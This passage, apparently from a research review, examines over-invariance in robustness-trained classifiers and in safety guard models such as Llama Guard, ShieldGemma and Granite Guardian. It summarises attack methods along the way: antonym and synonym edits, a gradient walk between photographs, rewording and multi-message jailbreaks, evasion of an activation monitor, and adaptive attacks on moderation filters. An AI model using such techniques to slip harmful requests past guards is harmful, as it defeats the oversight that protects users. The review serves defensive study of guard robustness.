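The gap between 37 and 88 percent matters more. A person with an image editor could turn most digits into other digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.4, and the program missed most of these changes. Researchers had been treating 0.4 as a radius within which the correct label stays the same, but for most MNIST digits the label can change within it.

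### Robust and ordinary digit classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues next ran classifiers on the pictures that people had relabelled and counted how often each classifier gave the new label. The "adversarially trained" model in the table learned from pictures that an attack had altered to fool it, each paired with its original label. The other two defended models use different designs. Some tests go beyond what a defence was designed to withstand. For example, the model trained at radius 0.3 was tested at 0.4.

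| Classifier | A few pixels | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Defended against few-pixel changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at radius 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended model did. But the radius columns are based on only about 21 and 37 pictures, and the comparison depends heavily on the undefended model. In the 2019 paper, the undefended model agreed with people on only 54 percent of the few-pixel pictures and none of the radius-0.3 ones. Two of the five defended models did slightly better than that on few-pixel changes. The defended models' few-pixel scores are the same in both papers, so the contrast grew because the undefended model's score improved.

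Tramèr and colleagues also ran a fairer test, which held the network's design fixed and varied only the training radius. Models trained at a larger radius agreed with people less often, and even a model trained at a radius of 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The over-invariance also extended further beyond the training radius than the protection did. A model trained at 0.3 withstood ordinary attacks on 92 percent of digits at that radius but only 7 percent at 0.4. In contrast, a model trained at 0.2 was more over-invariant than an undefended model on pictures altered by 0.3 or more.

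One classifier's designers had proved that, for 87 percent of the MNIST test pictures, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move its prediction away from the original, correct label. On the 100 automated radius-0.4 pictures, including those people had not relabelled, its predictions matched the original label 96 times and people's labels 63 percent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60 percent). On the 50 handmade pictures, they matched people's labels 12 percent of the time. A classifier that never changed its prediction would score about the same, because people had relabelled 37 percent of the first set and 88 percent of the second. The proof was sound, but for many pictures the label it guaranteed was no longer correct.

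Robustness training could still do more good than harm, depending on the radius. At radius 0.3, ordinary attacks fooled the undefended model on every digit but the adversarially trained model on only 8 percent. The invariance attack changed the label people gave to another 21 to 26 percent. An attacker using either method could therefore make the trained model err on roughly a third of digits, compared with all of them for the undefended model. At 0.4 most of that gain disappeared, since handmade alterations alone made the certified model err on 88 percent.

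### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

An over-invariant classifier can still score well on normal test data, and Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain how. Suppose each input has two numbers. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the correct label. The second is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in the cleaned-up dataset its sign nearly always matches the label. A developer requires the classifier to be robust to changes of up to 0.99 in each number. A classifier that reads the first number fails because an attacker can move +0.5 to −0.49, while one that reads the second passes because +1 can fall only to +0.01. The training favours the second number because its sign is harder to change, and the test data rarely reveal the mistake because they contain almost no inputs where the two signs disagree.

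One such feature in MNIST is the number of bright pixels, which should have little to do with whether a picture shows an 8 but predicts 8s fairly well and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel. A safety dataset could have such features too. If nearly all the forbidden requests in a homework assistant's training data concerned exam papers and nearly all the allowed ones concerned general methods, a guard could withstand heavy rewording by judging the topic alone. It would then accept a request to write out a pupil's whole exercise if the topic looked general.

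Training with variations that should not affect the label can help. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during robustness training, the models agreed with people more often on the altered pictures, but at large radii they still did worse than an undefended model.

### Later tests on pictures

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the digit experiment with one network design throughout. Adversarial training raised the share of ordinary attacks the model withstood from 0 to 88.9 percent, but lowered its agreement with people on digits altered by hand from 80.0 to 57.9 percent. This supports the 2020 finding without the changing baseline.

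They also tried to train the problem away with 500 digits that had been through the alteration program. The labels turned out to be crucial. When an undefended model learned from labels that the program had assigned, its accuracy on normal digits collapsed from 99.9 to 7.9 percent. With labels from ten human volunteers, accuracy stayed at 95 percent. Adding the altered digits after adversarial training brought agreement with people back up to 67 percent, but cut resistance to ordinary attacks to 52 percent. Training on both kinds of picture together worked better:

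| Training | Normal digits | Ordinary attacks withstood | Agreement with people on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The combined training recovered more than half of the lost agreement and reduced the protection by about a ninth. It required someone to judge what the altered pictures showed, a step that an invariance requirement lets developers skip.

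*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. It reverses the usual attack by changing a picture by at least a set amount while keeping the classifier's label the same. The pictures turned into coloured noise. In a pilot with five people, correct answers fell from 88 percent for slightly altered pictures to 8 percent for the most altered, while the classifier kept the original label with nearly full confidence. An adversarially trained model was as vulnerable as an undefended one, and Borji concludes that robustness to this attack is unrelated to robustness to the usual one.

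That conclusion is too strong for the question here. The attack already succeeded every time on the undefended model, so the experiment could not show that robustness training made anything worse. It does show that the training didn't help. The heavily altered pictures also fall outside Tramèr and colleagues' definition of over-invariance, because the definition applies only if a person can still say what the picture shows, and most volunteers chose "cannot tell".

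Borji also tested whether a monitor could catch such inputs. Monitors that look for low confidence flagged none of them, so a developer can't rely on a classifier's confidence to show when it has treated two very different inputs alike. A monitor that compares the network's internal activity with its activity on normal pictures flagged every one. Once the attack was designed to account for that monitor, the monitor flagged none and the attack still worked.

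### Walking from one photograph to another

The digit experiments start at one picture and look for a relabelled picture nearby, but they don't show whether an attacker could keep going. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) tested this on photographs in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, the closest laboratory case of walking along a chain of accepted neighbours. They credit Jacobsen and colleagues with pointing out earlier that very different pictures can produce nearly identical activity in a network. That earlier work needed specially designed reversible networks, whereas the new method works on ordinary ones.

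The method takes a source photograph, say of a goose, and a target, say of a Scottish terrier. It tries to reach the terrier while the classifier remains confident that it is looking at a goose. Let x be the current picture, t the target and g the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error on "goose" rises fastest. Moving straight towards the target would usually include some movement along g and so lower the confidence. The method subtracts that part and takes a small step in what remains:

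step = η · [(t − x) − g · ((t − x) · g) / ‖g‖²]

with η set to 0.01. If the target lay 3 units east and 4 units north, and confidence fell only towards the north, the method would go east. On a flat map it would soon run out of useful directions. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, so removing one direction leaves 150,527. Because the confidence surface is curved, each step can still cost a little confidence, and the method adds a small nudge back against g to recover it. It stops if confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting level. The researchers ran it for 400 steps.

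The method worked for almost any pair of photographs. With an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the final picture was almost indistinguishable from the terrier photograph, but the model still classified it as a goose with very high confidence.

The method can follow a bent path, but a straight one also works. When the researchers tested points on a straight line from the goose photograph to the final picture, the classifier's confidence in "goose" stayed high all the way, then dropped sharply just past the end. This happened for targets of every kind, so they describe the region the classifier labels "goose" as star-shaped, with the original photograph at the centre and an arm reaching towards pictures of every other class.

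Compared with the original terrier, the final picture shows the old problem of over-sensitivity, in which a faint disturbance makes the classifier label a terrier as a goose. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the largest change to any pixel value was about 0.05 on average. The new finding is that an unbroken line of pictures the classifier accepts as a goose connects this picture to a real goose. Pictures from standard attacks lack this connection, since the classifier's confidence dropped to nearly zero along straight lines between them and a real example of the class they imitate.

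The researchers tested whether robustness training widens the accepted region, using about 1,000 source photographs with five targets each. They measured confidence in the source class along the straight paths and across the triangles formed by a source and two of its final pictures. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, an image classifier that uses the same transformer design as language models. The last column gives a standard estimate of how different the final picture looks from the target, with lower values for closer matches.

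| Model | Confidence on source | Along paths | Across triangles | Visible difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.219 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes over-invariance worse, and the ResNet-50 triangles support this. The ordinary model has thin star arms with low confidence across much of the space between them, while the robust model has high confidence across most of that space. The robust ResNet-50 was trained to withstand changes of only 4/255 (about 0.016) per pixel, but its accepted region extended far beyond that.

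The robust version of DeiT-S, by contrast, was less confident across the triangles, and its final pictures still showed visible traces of the source photograph. Even for ResNet-50, the walk ended further from the target after robustness training. Robust training may therefore have filled in the high-confidence region near the source while making it harder to get all the way to another class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the results resembled those for ResNet-50. Robust models were more confident across the triangles relative to their confidence on the source, and the walks ended further from their targets.

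In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give more reason to doubt that robust training widens these regions in general. They sampled pictures that a classifier assigned to a class with more than 90 percent confidence, and estimated the number of independent directions in which those pictures varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, they varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. Almost any picture is therefore close to one that the classifier confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller confident regions, with about 250 directions in the best. In a few classes of the most robust networks, the sampled pictures looked like horses, dogs or deer, whereas samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

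But robust classifiers are also generally less confident. On CIFAR-10 test photographs that they label correctly, their confidence is typically only 60 to 70 percent. A fixed cut-off of 90 percent thus excludes many inputs that a robust classifier accepts, including real photographs. If a guard accepts anything scoring above 0.5, a shrinking region above 0.9 is little evidence of how much the guard accepts. Balasubramanian and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also measuring the share of each triangle where confidence stays within 0.1 of the source photograph's. With robust training, that share rose from 51 to 79 percent for ResNet-50 and fell from 67 to 43 percent for DeiT-S. Whether robust training widens the region seems to depend on the network.

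An outsider could not easily carry out such a walk on a deployed system, because every step uses the gradient, which requires access to the classifier's internals. Building the path on a similar model may not help. Borji found that extreme pictures made for one ImageNet classifier kept their label on a second one only about 10 percent of the time. The altered digits required no such access, since Tramèr and colleagues made them without using any classifier. Text also has no straight line of intermediate requests for a walk to follow.

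### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to language. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that researchers adapt to classify text, to keep the same prediction when words are replaced with synonyms, and measured whether the models then became less sensitive to antonyms. In one of the two main tasks, MNLI, the model must determine whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, QQP, it must determine whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Replacing a word with its opposite usually changes the right answer in both tasks.

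For robustness training they used SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training and keeps the original label. A word's synonyms were its near neighbours in a set of word vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Antonyms came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the model's prediction changed, while the antonym attack could replace only one word and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. In one example, the antonym attack changed "employers" to "employee" in the second of two sentences, and the model still predicted that the first sentence, which was about employers, supported the second.

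After SAFER training, BERT's synonym failures on MNLI fell from 37 to 11 percent, but its antonym failures rose from 57 to 63 percent. RoBERTa's synonym failures fell from 31 to 10 percent, while its antonym failures rose from 56 to 67 percent. Accuracy on unaltered sentences dropped by less than two points for both models, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little difference. On QQP, BERT's synonym failures fell from 21 to 5 percent and its antonym failures rose from 45 to 50 percent.

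The antonym increase is small compared with the synonym gain, and most of the antonym problem existed before any robustness training. For security, though, the two figures don't simply offset each other, because either kind of edit can get a harmful text accepted. Antonyms were already the more successful edit against ordinary BERT, so an attacker who could choose would have used them both before and after the training. The training would have raised that attacker's success rate by six percentage points.

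The trade-off did not appear in every test. A2T, a more traditional form of adversarial training that Chen and colleagues also tried, cut BERT's synonym failures on MNLI to 22 percent and left its antonym failures roughly unchanged at 57 percent. On QQP, it reduced both, to 15 and 36 percent. When Chen and colleagues inserted or removed a "not" instead of using an antonym, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. Training SAFER with smaller batches lowered synonym failures further and raised antonym failures further, which they take as a sign that the model was fitting the synonym examples too closely.

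The edits are imperfect. Swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the right answer. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports "we should have some outdoor activities", and so does the version that says the weather is bad. The automated antonym attack counts the model's unchanged answer as a failure in such cases, even though it is correct. Some synonym edits are also bad English, such as "Employers have incessant to operate motor vehicles". The absolute failure rates are therefore rough, but comparisons between training methods are more reliable because every method was tested on the same kinds of edit.

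Chen and colleagues had also planned to test toxicity detection, the task closest to a safety filter. They used comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and changed the correct label by adding or removing toxic words. They left out the results because adding toxic words fooled the classifier almost 100 percent of the time, so robustness training could hardly have made it worse. That decision is reasonable for a study of trade-offs, but it leaves out the results most relevant to safety filters. The high success rate also suggests that a toxicity classifier can be severely over-invariant without any robustness training.

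Researchers still build the same requirement into text classifiers. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) aims to certify that a classifier gives the original label to every sentence an attacker can make by replacing words with their nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. For a sentence of 20 words with eight neighbours each, that would cover 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, sentences. The certificate assumes that the original label is correct for all of them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that defending against one class of attack sometimes increases vulnerability to others.

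### Training text classifiers against both errors

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, balanced adversarial training, uses a contrastive loss. This is a training penalty that pulls some pairs of inputs together in the model's internal representation and pushes others apart. Each training sentence x gets a synonym version x_s and an antonym version x_a. If d is the distance between two representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, the pairwise form of the penalty is

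α · d(x, x_s) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_a))

The first term shrinks as the synonym version moves closer to the original, and the second shrinks as the antonym version moves away, reaching zero at distance m. In the experiments, m = 1 worked best, with α = 1 and β = 1.2 for BERT on MNLI. If the synonym version starts at a distance of 0.1 and the antonym version at 0.3, the penalty is 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. Moving the antonym version out to 0.9 reduces it to 0.22. The triplet form uses a single term, max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)), which penalises the model unless the antonym version is at least m further from the original than the synonym version is. Either penalty is added to the ordinary training loss.

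Neither form requires knowing the right answer for the antonym version, only that it differs from the original answer. The method assumes that every antonym swap changes the answer.

| Model on MNLI | Training | Synonym failures | Antonym failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| BERT | SAFER | 11% | 63% |
| BERT | Balanced, triplet form | 26% | 34% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 31% | 56% |
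| RoBERTa | SAFER | 10% | 67% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, triplet form | 28% | 33% |

Balanced training reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training and kept accuracy about the same, but it lost more than half of SAFER's protection against synonyms. The balanced models are still much the hardest to beat for an attacker who can choose the edit, since the best single method succeeds against BERT 34 percent of the time instead of 63. The balance was even better on QQP, where BERT failed on 16 percent of each kind of edit.

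These results show that training can reduce a known form of over-invariance, but not that it reduces unknown forms, because the test antonyms came from the same database as the training antonyms. Balasubramanian and colleagues doubted that contrastive training could fix the photograph classifiers. A developer could separate two particular classes, but the arms of the star extend towards every other class, and finding one problematic picture takes hundreds of steps. Similarly, a text classifier trained to detect antonyms might still miss a changed quantity, an added purpose or a different person in the request.

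### What carries over to safety classifiers

Over-invariance in these experiments comes from a poor similarity measure or from a spurious feature that remains after the permitted changes. Neither cause is specific to digits or antonyms, and a guard model that learns to ignore rewording could have both problems.

The size of the effect is much harder to predict. BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and a larger model may be better at detecting that one changed word has reversed a request, but it may also be better at finding spurious features that survive rewording. None of these experiments varies language model size enough to tell.

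The similarity measure probably matters more than model size. SAFER treats words as interchangeable if their vectors are close, regardless of the sentence around them. A developer who trains a guard on whole paraphrases, and checks that each preserves the meaning, imposes a much narrower requirement. If the checks work, the training is unlikely to make the guard overlook real differences. The looser the checks, the more the guard's training resembles that of the digit classifiers at radius 0.4.

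The experiments also don't separate errors that would help an attacker from errors that would only cause over-refusal. The antonym failures that Chen and colleagues report on MNLI include changes in both directions between "follows" and "contradicts", so we can't infer from a six-point rise there how many more harmful requests a guard would accept.

Evaluators can also disagree about the right answer. They all gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits but reached no agreement on 18 of the 100 digits altered by a few pixels. Requests near a safety boundary would divide people more often. Leaving disputed requests out of a test would underrepresent the guard's behavior where an attacker is most likely to look, while including them requires a policy precise enough to settle the disputes.

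To be useful, an attack must also get a harmful request past the guard in a form that still makes sense to the model that answers it, which none of these experiments requires. An altered digit, for example, only has to look like another digit. Having to make sense to the model rules out all noise pictures and much of what the synonym attack produced. It is less of an obstacle to single-word changes, which leave the rest of the sentence intact.

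The experiments suggest that developers could easily extend the usual robustness test. Besides rewordings that should leave the verdict unchanged, the test set can include minimal edits that should change it, with people confirming the labels. HaloGuard's developers generate pairs that differ by such an edit for training. Rauter and colleagues' failed run shows why the confirmation matters, since 500 automatically labelled pictures ruined a classifier that had been almost perfect.

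## Experiments on guard models and rewordings

Most research on guard models concerns verdicts that change when a text is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Any harm from invariance requirements has to be weighed against the harm this inconsistency already causes.

### Same content, different outcome

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on the same harmful instructions in different forms, such as one message or several, and text or pictures of text. Averaged over models, single-message attacks succeeded 21.0 percent of the time and multi-message attacks 24.1 percent, but the two forms often succeeded on different instructions. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 percent worked only over several messages and 8.3 percent only in a single one. An attacker who tried both forms would therefore have succeeded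 with about 70 percent more instructions than one who used only single messages.

Broomfield and colleagues count two inputs as equivalent only if they mean the same thing and are equally harmful. This definition rules out a chain of equivalent inputs from an allowed request to a forbidden one, but applying it requires knowing how harmful each input is.

They also built a defence in which a language model rewrites each input as a plain English instruction and the system passes the rewritten version to the chatbot. If the chatbot refuses, the user gets that refusal; otherwise, the chatbot responds to the original input. With GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of two strong image-based attacks from 44 to 6 percent, while wrong refusals rose from 13 to 17 percent. The defence is a "refuse if any" rule applied to two versions of the input. A bad rewrite can cause a wrong refusal, but it can't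 let through an attack that the chatbot would otherwise refuse, because the chatbot must also accept the original.

Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, had language models write natural questions that were related to requests a chatbot refuses but did not have to mean the same thing. Addepalli (2025), in *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, reported that GPT-4o had refused every original request in a standard test set, but the related questions raised the attack success rate above 90 percent. Some of these questions ask for something slightly different, so the result reflects both inconsistent refusals and real changes in meaning.

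Some defences make small changes to a prompt and treat unstable results as a sign of an attack. According to Addepalli, these defences did not lower the attack success rate at all. The chatbot apparently also accepted prompts similar to the harmful questions, and in that case requiring similar prompts to get the same result would preserve the mistake.

Newer models still answer inconsistently when a request is reworded. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, each in five wordings. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely for 53 percent of the requests, all five unsafely for 21 percent, and inconsistently for 25 percent. A test of consistency alone would count the 21 percent as successes. The shares are approximate because the automated grader rated answers to these requests as less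 harmful than people did.

Guard models can be just as inconsistent. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that framing that left a reply's content unchanged changed many of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, mostly from unsafe to safe.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger found much less sensitivity to English wording in guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. They reworded the user's instruction in six ways and compared the results with a placebo that changed only the spacing. For general-purpose models acting as guards, rewording changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than the placebo did. The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, didn't change a single verdict in 3,660 comparisons, even when the researchers withheld the instruction. Its verdicts were robust to rewording because they didn't depend on the instruction. That may be harmless on this benchmark, where the proposed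 action and the history seem to provide enough evidence, but it would be harmful in a task where the verdict should depend on what the user asked.

### What retries are worth

If each rewording has an independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n rewordings passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent, an attacker who tries 100 rewordings succeeds 63 percent of the time. Cutting p to 0.1 percent lowers that to just under 10 percent, but an attacker who can send 1,000 rewordings still succeeds 63 percent of the time.

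Real rewordings are not independent, and how far they depart from independence matters as much as p does. Two guards can each pass 1 percent of all rewordings of harmful requests but differ in how much retrying helps an attacker. If a guard passes 1 percent of the wordings of every request, trying 100 random wordings of any one request works 63 percent of the time. If it passes every wording of one request in a hundred and no wording of the rest, retrying is useless, and an attacker with a particular request in mind succeeds 1 percent of the time.

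Perfect consistency could therefore remove nearly all of the gain from retrying without making the guard any more accurate on average. This is a strong argument for the requirement, but an attacker who would accept any of several harmful requests can still look for one that always passes. Consistency training may also lead the guard to give the wrong verdict on every wording of a request.

### Training a guard on its own verdicts

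Pinneri and Louizos tried to remove this variation from guards that judge a chatbot's replies. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote a reply to each prompt, reworded the reply, and judged whether each rewording kept the meaning. The resulting sets of rewordings had no human labels.

If the judge accepts a rewording that changes the meaning, the guard learns to ignore a real difference. Out of 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale of 0 to 5, the judge accepted about 300. Of those, 108 were rated below 4 ("very similar"), which gives the judge a precision of 64 percent. Most of the 108 were rated just below 4, and only 8 were below the middle of the scale.

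The training sets were probably cleaner than 64 percent suggests, because most of Qwen's deliberate rewordings presumably did keep the meaning. On the test pairs, the judge accepted about 10 percent of those it should have rejected and 57 percent of those it should have accepted. If one in ten of Qwen's rewordings had changed the meaning, and the judge had the same error rates on them, only about 2 percent of the accepted ones would be wrong. The true share could be higher, because rewordings that change the meaning usually change it only slightly, and the judge made most of its mistakes on near misses.

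One published example treats "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a rewording of "Don't let anyone in", although the first sentence lets authorised people in. Before training, Llama Guard 8B flagged "Don't let anyone in" with a safety score of 0.21 and accepted the other sentence at 0.90. After training, it flagged both, at 0.12 and 0.44. Advice to prevent unauthorised access is harmless by itself, so consistency seems to have produced a wrong refusal here.

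Training then pulls the guard's scores for each set towards a common target. Pinneri and Louizos compare three targets: the mean, the median and a "skew-aware" rule of their own. The skew-aware rule first converts each score p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then computes Bowley's skewness,

(Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the quartiles. A positive value means that the scores stretch upwards from a lower cluster, and the rule sets the target low, at around the 25th percentile. A negative value means that they stretch downwards from a higher cluster, and the rule sets it at around the 75th. For roughly symmetric scores it uses about the 40th.

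Pinneri and Louizos call this rule conservative. To test that description, suppose that two harmful replies have five wordings each, so that every score above 0.5 is a mistake:

| Safety scores | Wordings accepted | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2 of 5 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 of 5 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The rule is the most cautious of the three in the first row and the most permissive in the second, where it overrides two correct alarms. In these examples, it strengthens whatever verdict most wordings already get. In the earlier example with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the rule would override the single correct alarm (0.2) even at its lowest setting, the 25th percentile, which for five scores is normally the second-lowest, here 0.7.

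### Flip rates before and after

Pinneri and Louizos trained six guards this way: Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters, or 1B and 8B), IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B and 8B) and ShieldGemma (2B and 9B). With the skew-aware target, Llama Guard 8B's average label flip rate fell from 44.5 to 24.7 percent. Across the six guards, the average reduction was about 58 percent.

These averages are hard to interpret. Pinneri and Louizos sort the original replies into three groups by score (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe), compute a flip rate for each, and take the plain mean, so a group with few replies counts as much as a group with many. For the trained Llama Guard 8B, the mean of the three published rates is 27.8 percent, not the reported 24.7.

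The average flip rate can also fall without any verdict changing. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident scores, makes them less extreme but never moves them across 0.5. It cut the average flip rate of the untrained ShieldGemma 9B from 29.8 to 1.1 percent only by moving replies between groups.

Dividing the replies by the guard's verdict on the original avoids that problem:

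| Guard | Flagged replies with an accepted rewording, before → after | Accepted replies with a flagged rewording, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% |

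The flips in the middle column, which help an attacker who retries, became less common in all six guards. Even in the best case, though, a third of flagged replies still had at least one wording that passed. For Llama Guard 8B the improvement was only nine points, much less than a reader would expect from the headline figure.

The flips in the last column became more common in five of the six guards but remained rare. Each is an accepted reply that the guard flags in some other wording. The flip rate counts wrong refusals of harmless replies together with correct alarms about harmful ones. Training also moved some replies across the threshold, so the groups before and after training don't contain exactly the same replies.

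### Consistent because permissive

Mean targets generally made the guards more consistent than skew-aware targets did. The larger guards flipped their verdicts on 14 percent of ambiguous replies with mean targets and 29 percent with skew-aware targets. The smaller guards flipped on 3 percent and 32 percent, respectively.

But using the mean made the guards slightly less accurate. On BeaverTails, a collection of replies with human safety labels, accuracy fell by 0.7 percent of its previous value in the larger guards and 1.3 percent in the smaller ones. Pinneri and Louizos attribute both results to scores drifting upwards, which means that a guard flips less often partly because it is biased towards rating every reply safe. Some guards no longer placed any replies in the confidently unsafe group.

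The loss of accuracy is small, but it may understate the security problem because accuracy counts wrong acceptances and wrong refusals together. If verdicts moved only towards "safe", wrong refusals fell, so wrong acceptances rose by more than the total error did.

*Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about medical images. One model changed its answer under rewording in only 1.5 percent of cases, the lowest flip rate in the study. Yet 98.5 percent of its results were what the study calls dangerous, meaning that the answer was stable but not grounded in the image. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between flip rate and the rate of dangerous results was −0.89. Part of that correlation follows from the definition, since only stable answers can count as dangerous.

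The skew-aware rule seems to have mostly avoided the drift on this data. Accuracy rose in five of the six guards, by between 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points, and fell by 0.1 points in Granite Guardian 2B. This is good evidence against a general slide towards accepting everything, but weaker evidence about wrong acceptances in particular, since fewer wrong refusals could also explain the gain. A low flip rate also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. After training, ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest average flip rate of the six, 6.5 percent, but still misjudged about half of BeaverTails.

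Training had different effects in two published examples from Llama Guard 8B. Before training, the guard flagged a sentence saying that the Mexican flag should not fly in the United States, with a score of 0.21, but accepted a pirate-style version at 0.85. After training, it accepted the original at 0.56 and flagged the pirate version at 0.44. The scores were closer together, but an attacker could still get past the guard, now by using the original wording. In the other example, the guard initially accepted both wordings of a sexist remark about women and computer science, at 0.94 and 0.90. After training, it flagged both, at 0.44 and 0.40. Training can therefore correct a mistake the guard makes on both wordings, even though the loss measures only agreement between them. Two examples are too few to show which outcome is more common.

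Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that the guards had not seen in training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate. Flips among confidently unsafe replies fell in all six guards. Flips among confidently safe replies rose in three:

| Guard | Flips among confidently safe replies, before → after |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 49.4% → 30.3% |
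| Granite Guardian 8B | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 11.5% → 10.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9.7% → 4.0% |

Training did not make these three guards more consistent on accepted replies when the replies were reworded in new styles. The extra flips are from "safe" to "unsafe", so they are more likely to annoy ordinary users than to help attackers.

Pinneri and Louizos designed the method for ordinary variation in language. They did not test adversarial attacks or build harmful replies that closely resemble safe ones. Their results show that the guards became more consistent within sets of rewordings. They do not show whether acceptance spread from a safe reply to a similar harmful one, as it spread from a sentence to its opposite in the antonym experiments. Measuring that would require pairs of similar texts with different correct verdicts.

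### Harmful requests with harmless twins

Researchers already use such pairs, though mostly to measure over-refusal. *Membrane* (2026) describes pairing harmful prompts with similar harmless ones as the established method behind two earlier test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, contains harmless prompts with words that look dangerous. A model relying on keywords might refuse, for example, a question about killing a frozen computer process.

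The same pairs can reveal wrong acceptances if the test scores both halves. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, merged several collections of harmful prompts, removed near-duplicates, and gave each of the remaining 417 a harmless counterpart on the same topic. In one pair, the harmless request is for a poem about the Holocaust and the harmful one is for a poem that glorifies it. They ran six filters on the plain prompts, without any attempt to disguise them:

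| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter | 99% | 14% |

These figures also limit how often a filter can have treated both halves of a pair alike. Llama Guard missed 4 percent of the harmful prompts, so it can have accepted both halves in at most 4 percent of pairs. It can have flagged both in at most 6 percent. PromptGuard flagged everything, so it never distinguished between the halves, and it would have scored perfectly on a test of paraphrase consistency. (Its developers trained it to detect manipulation of a chatbot rather than harmful topics, so this was not its intended job.)

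Llama Guard's result is evidence against gross over-invariance. However, the two halves of a pair often differ a good deal in wording, even though they share a topic, and most of the harmful halves are blatant. The halves are much further apart than neighbouring requests in a chain, so a guard could distinguish between them and still miss a single changed word.

Fixed prompts are also a poor test of how a filter handles an attacker who adapts to it. In a small follow-up test, Xin and colleagues let an automated attack use the moderation service's verdicts. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28 to 88 percent, compared with 98 percent without it.

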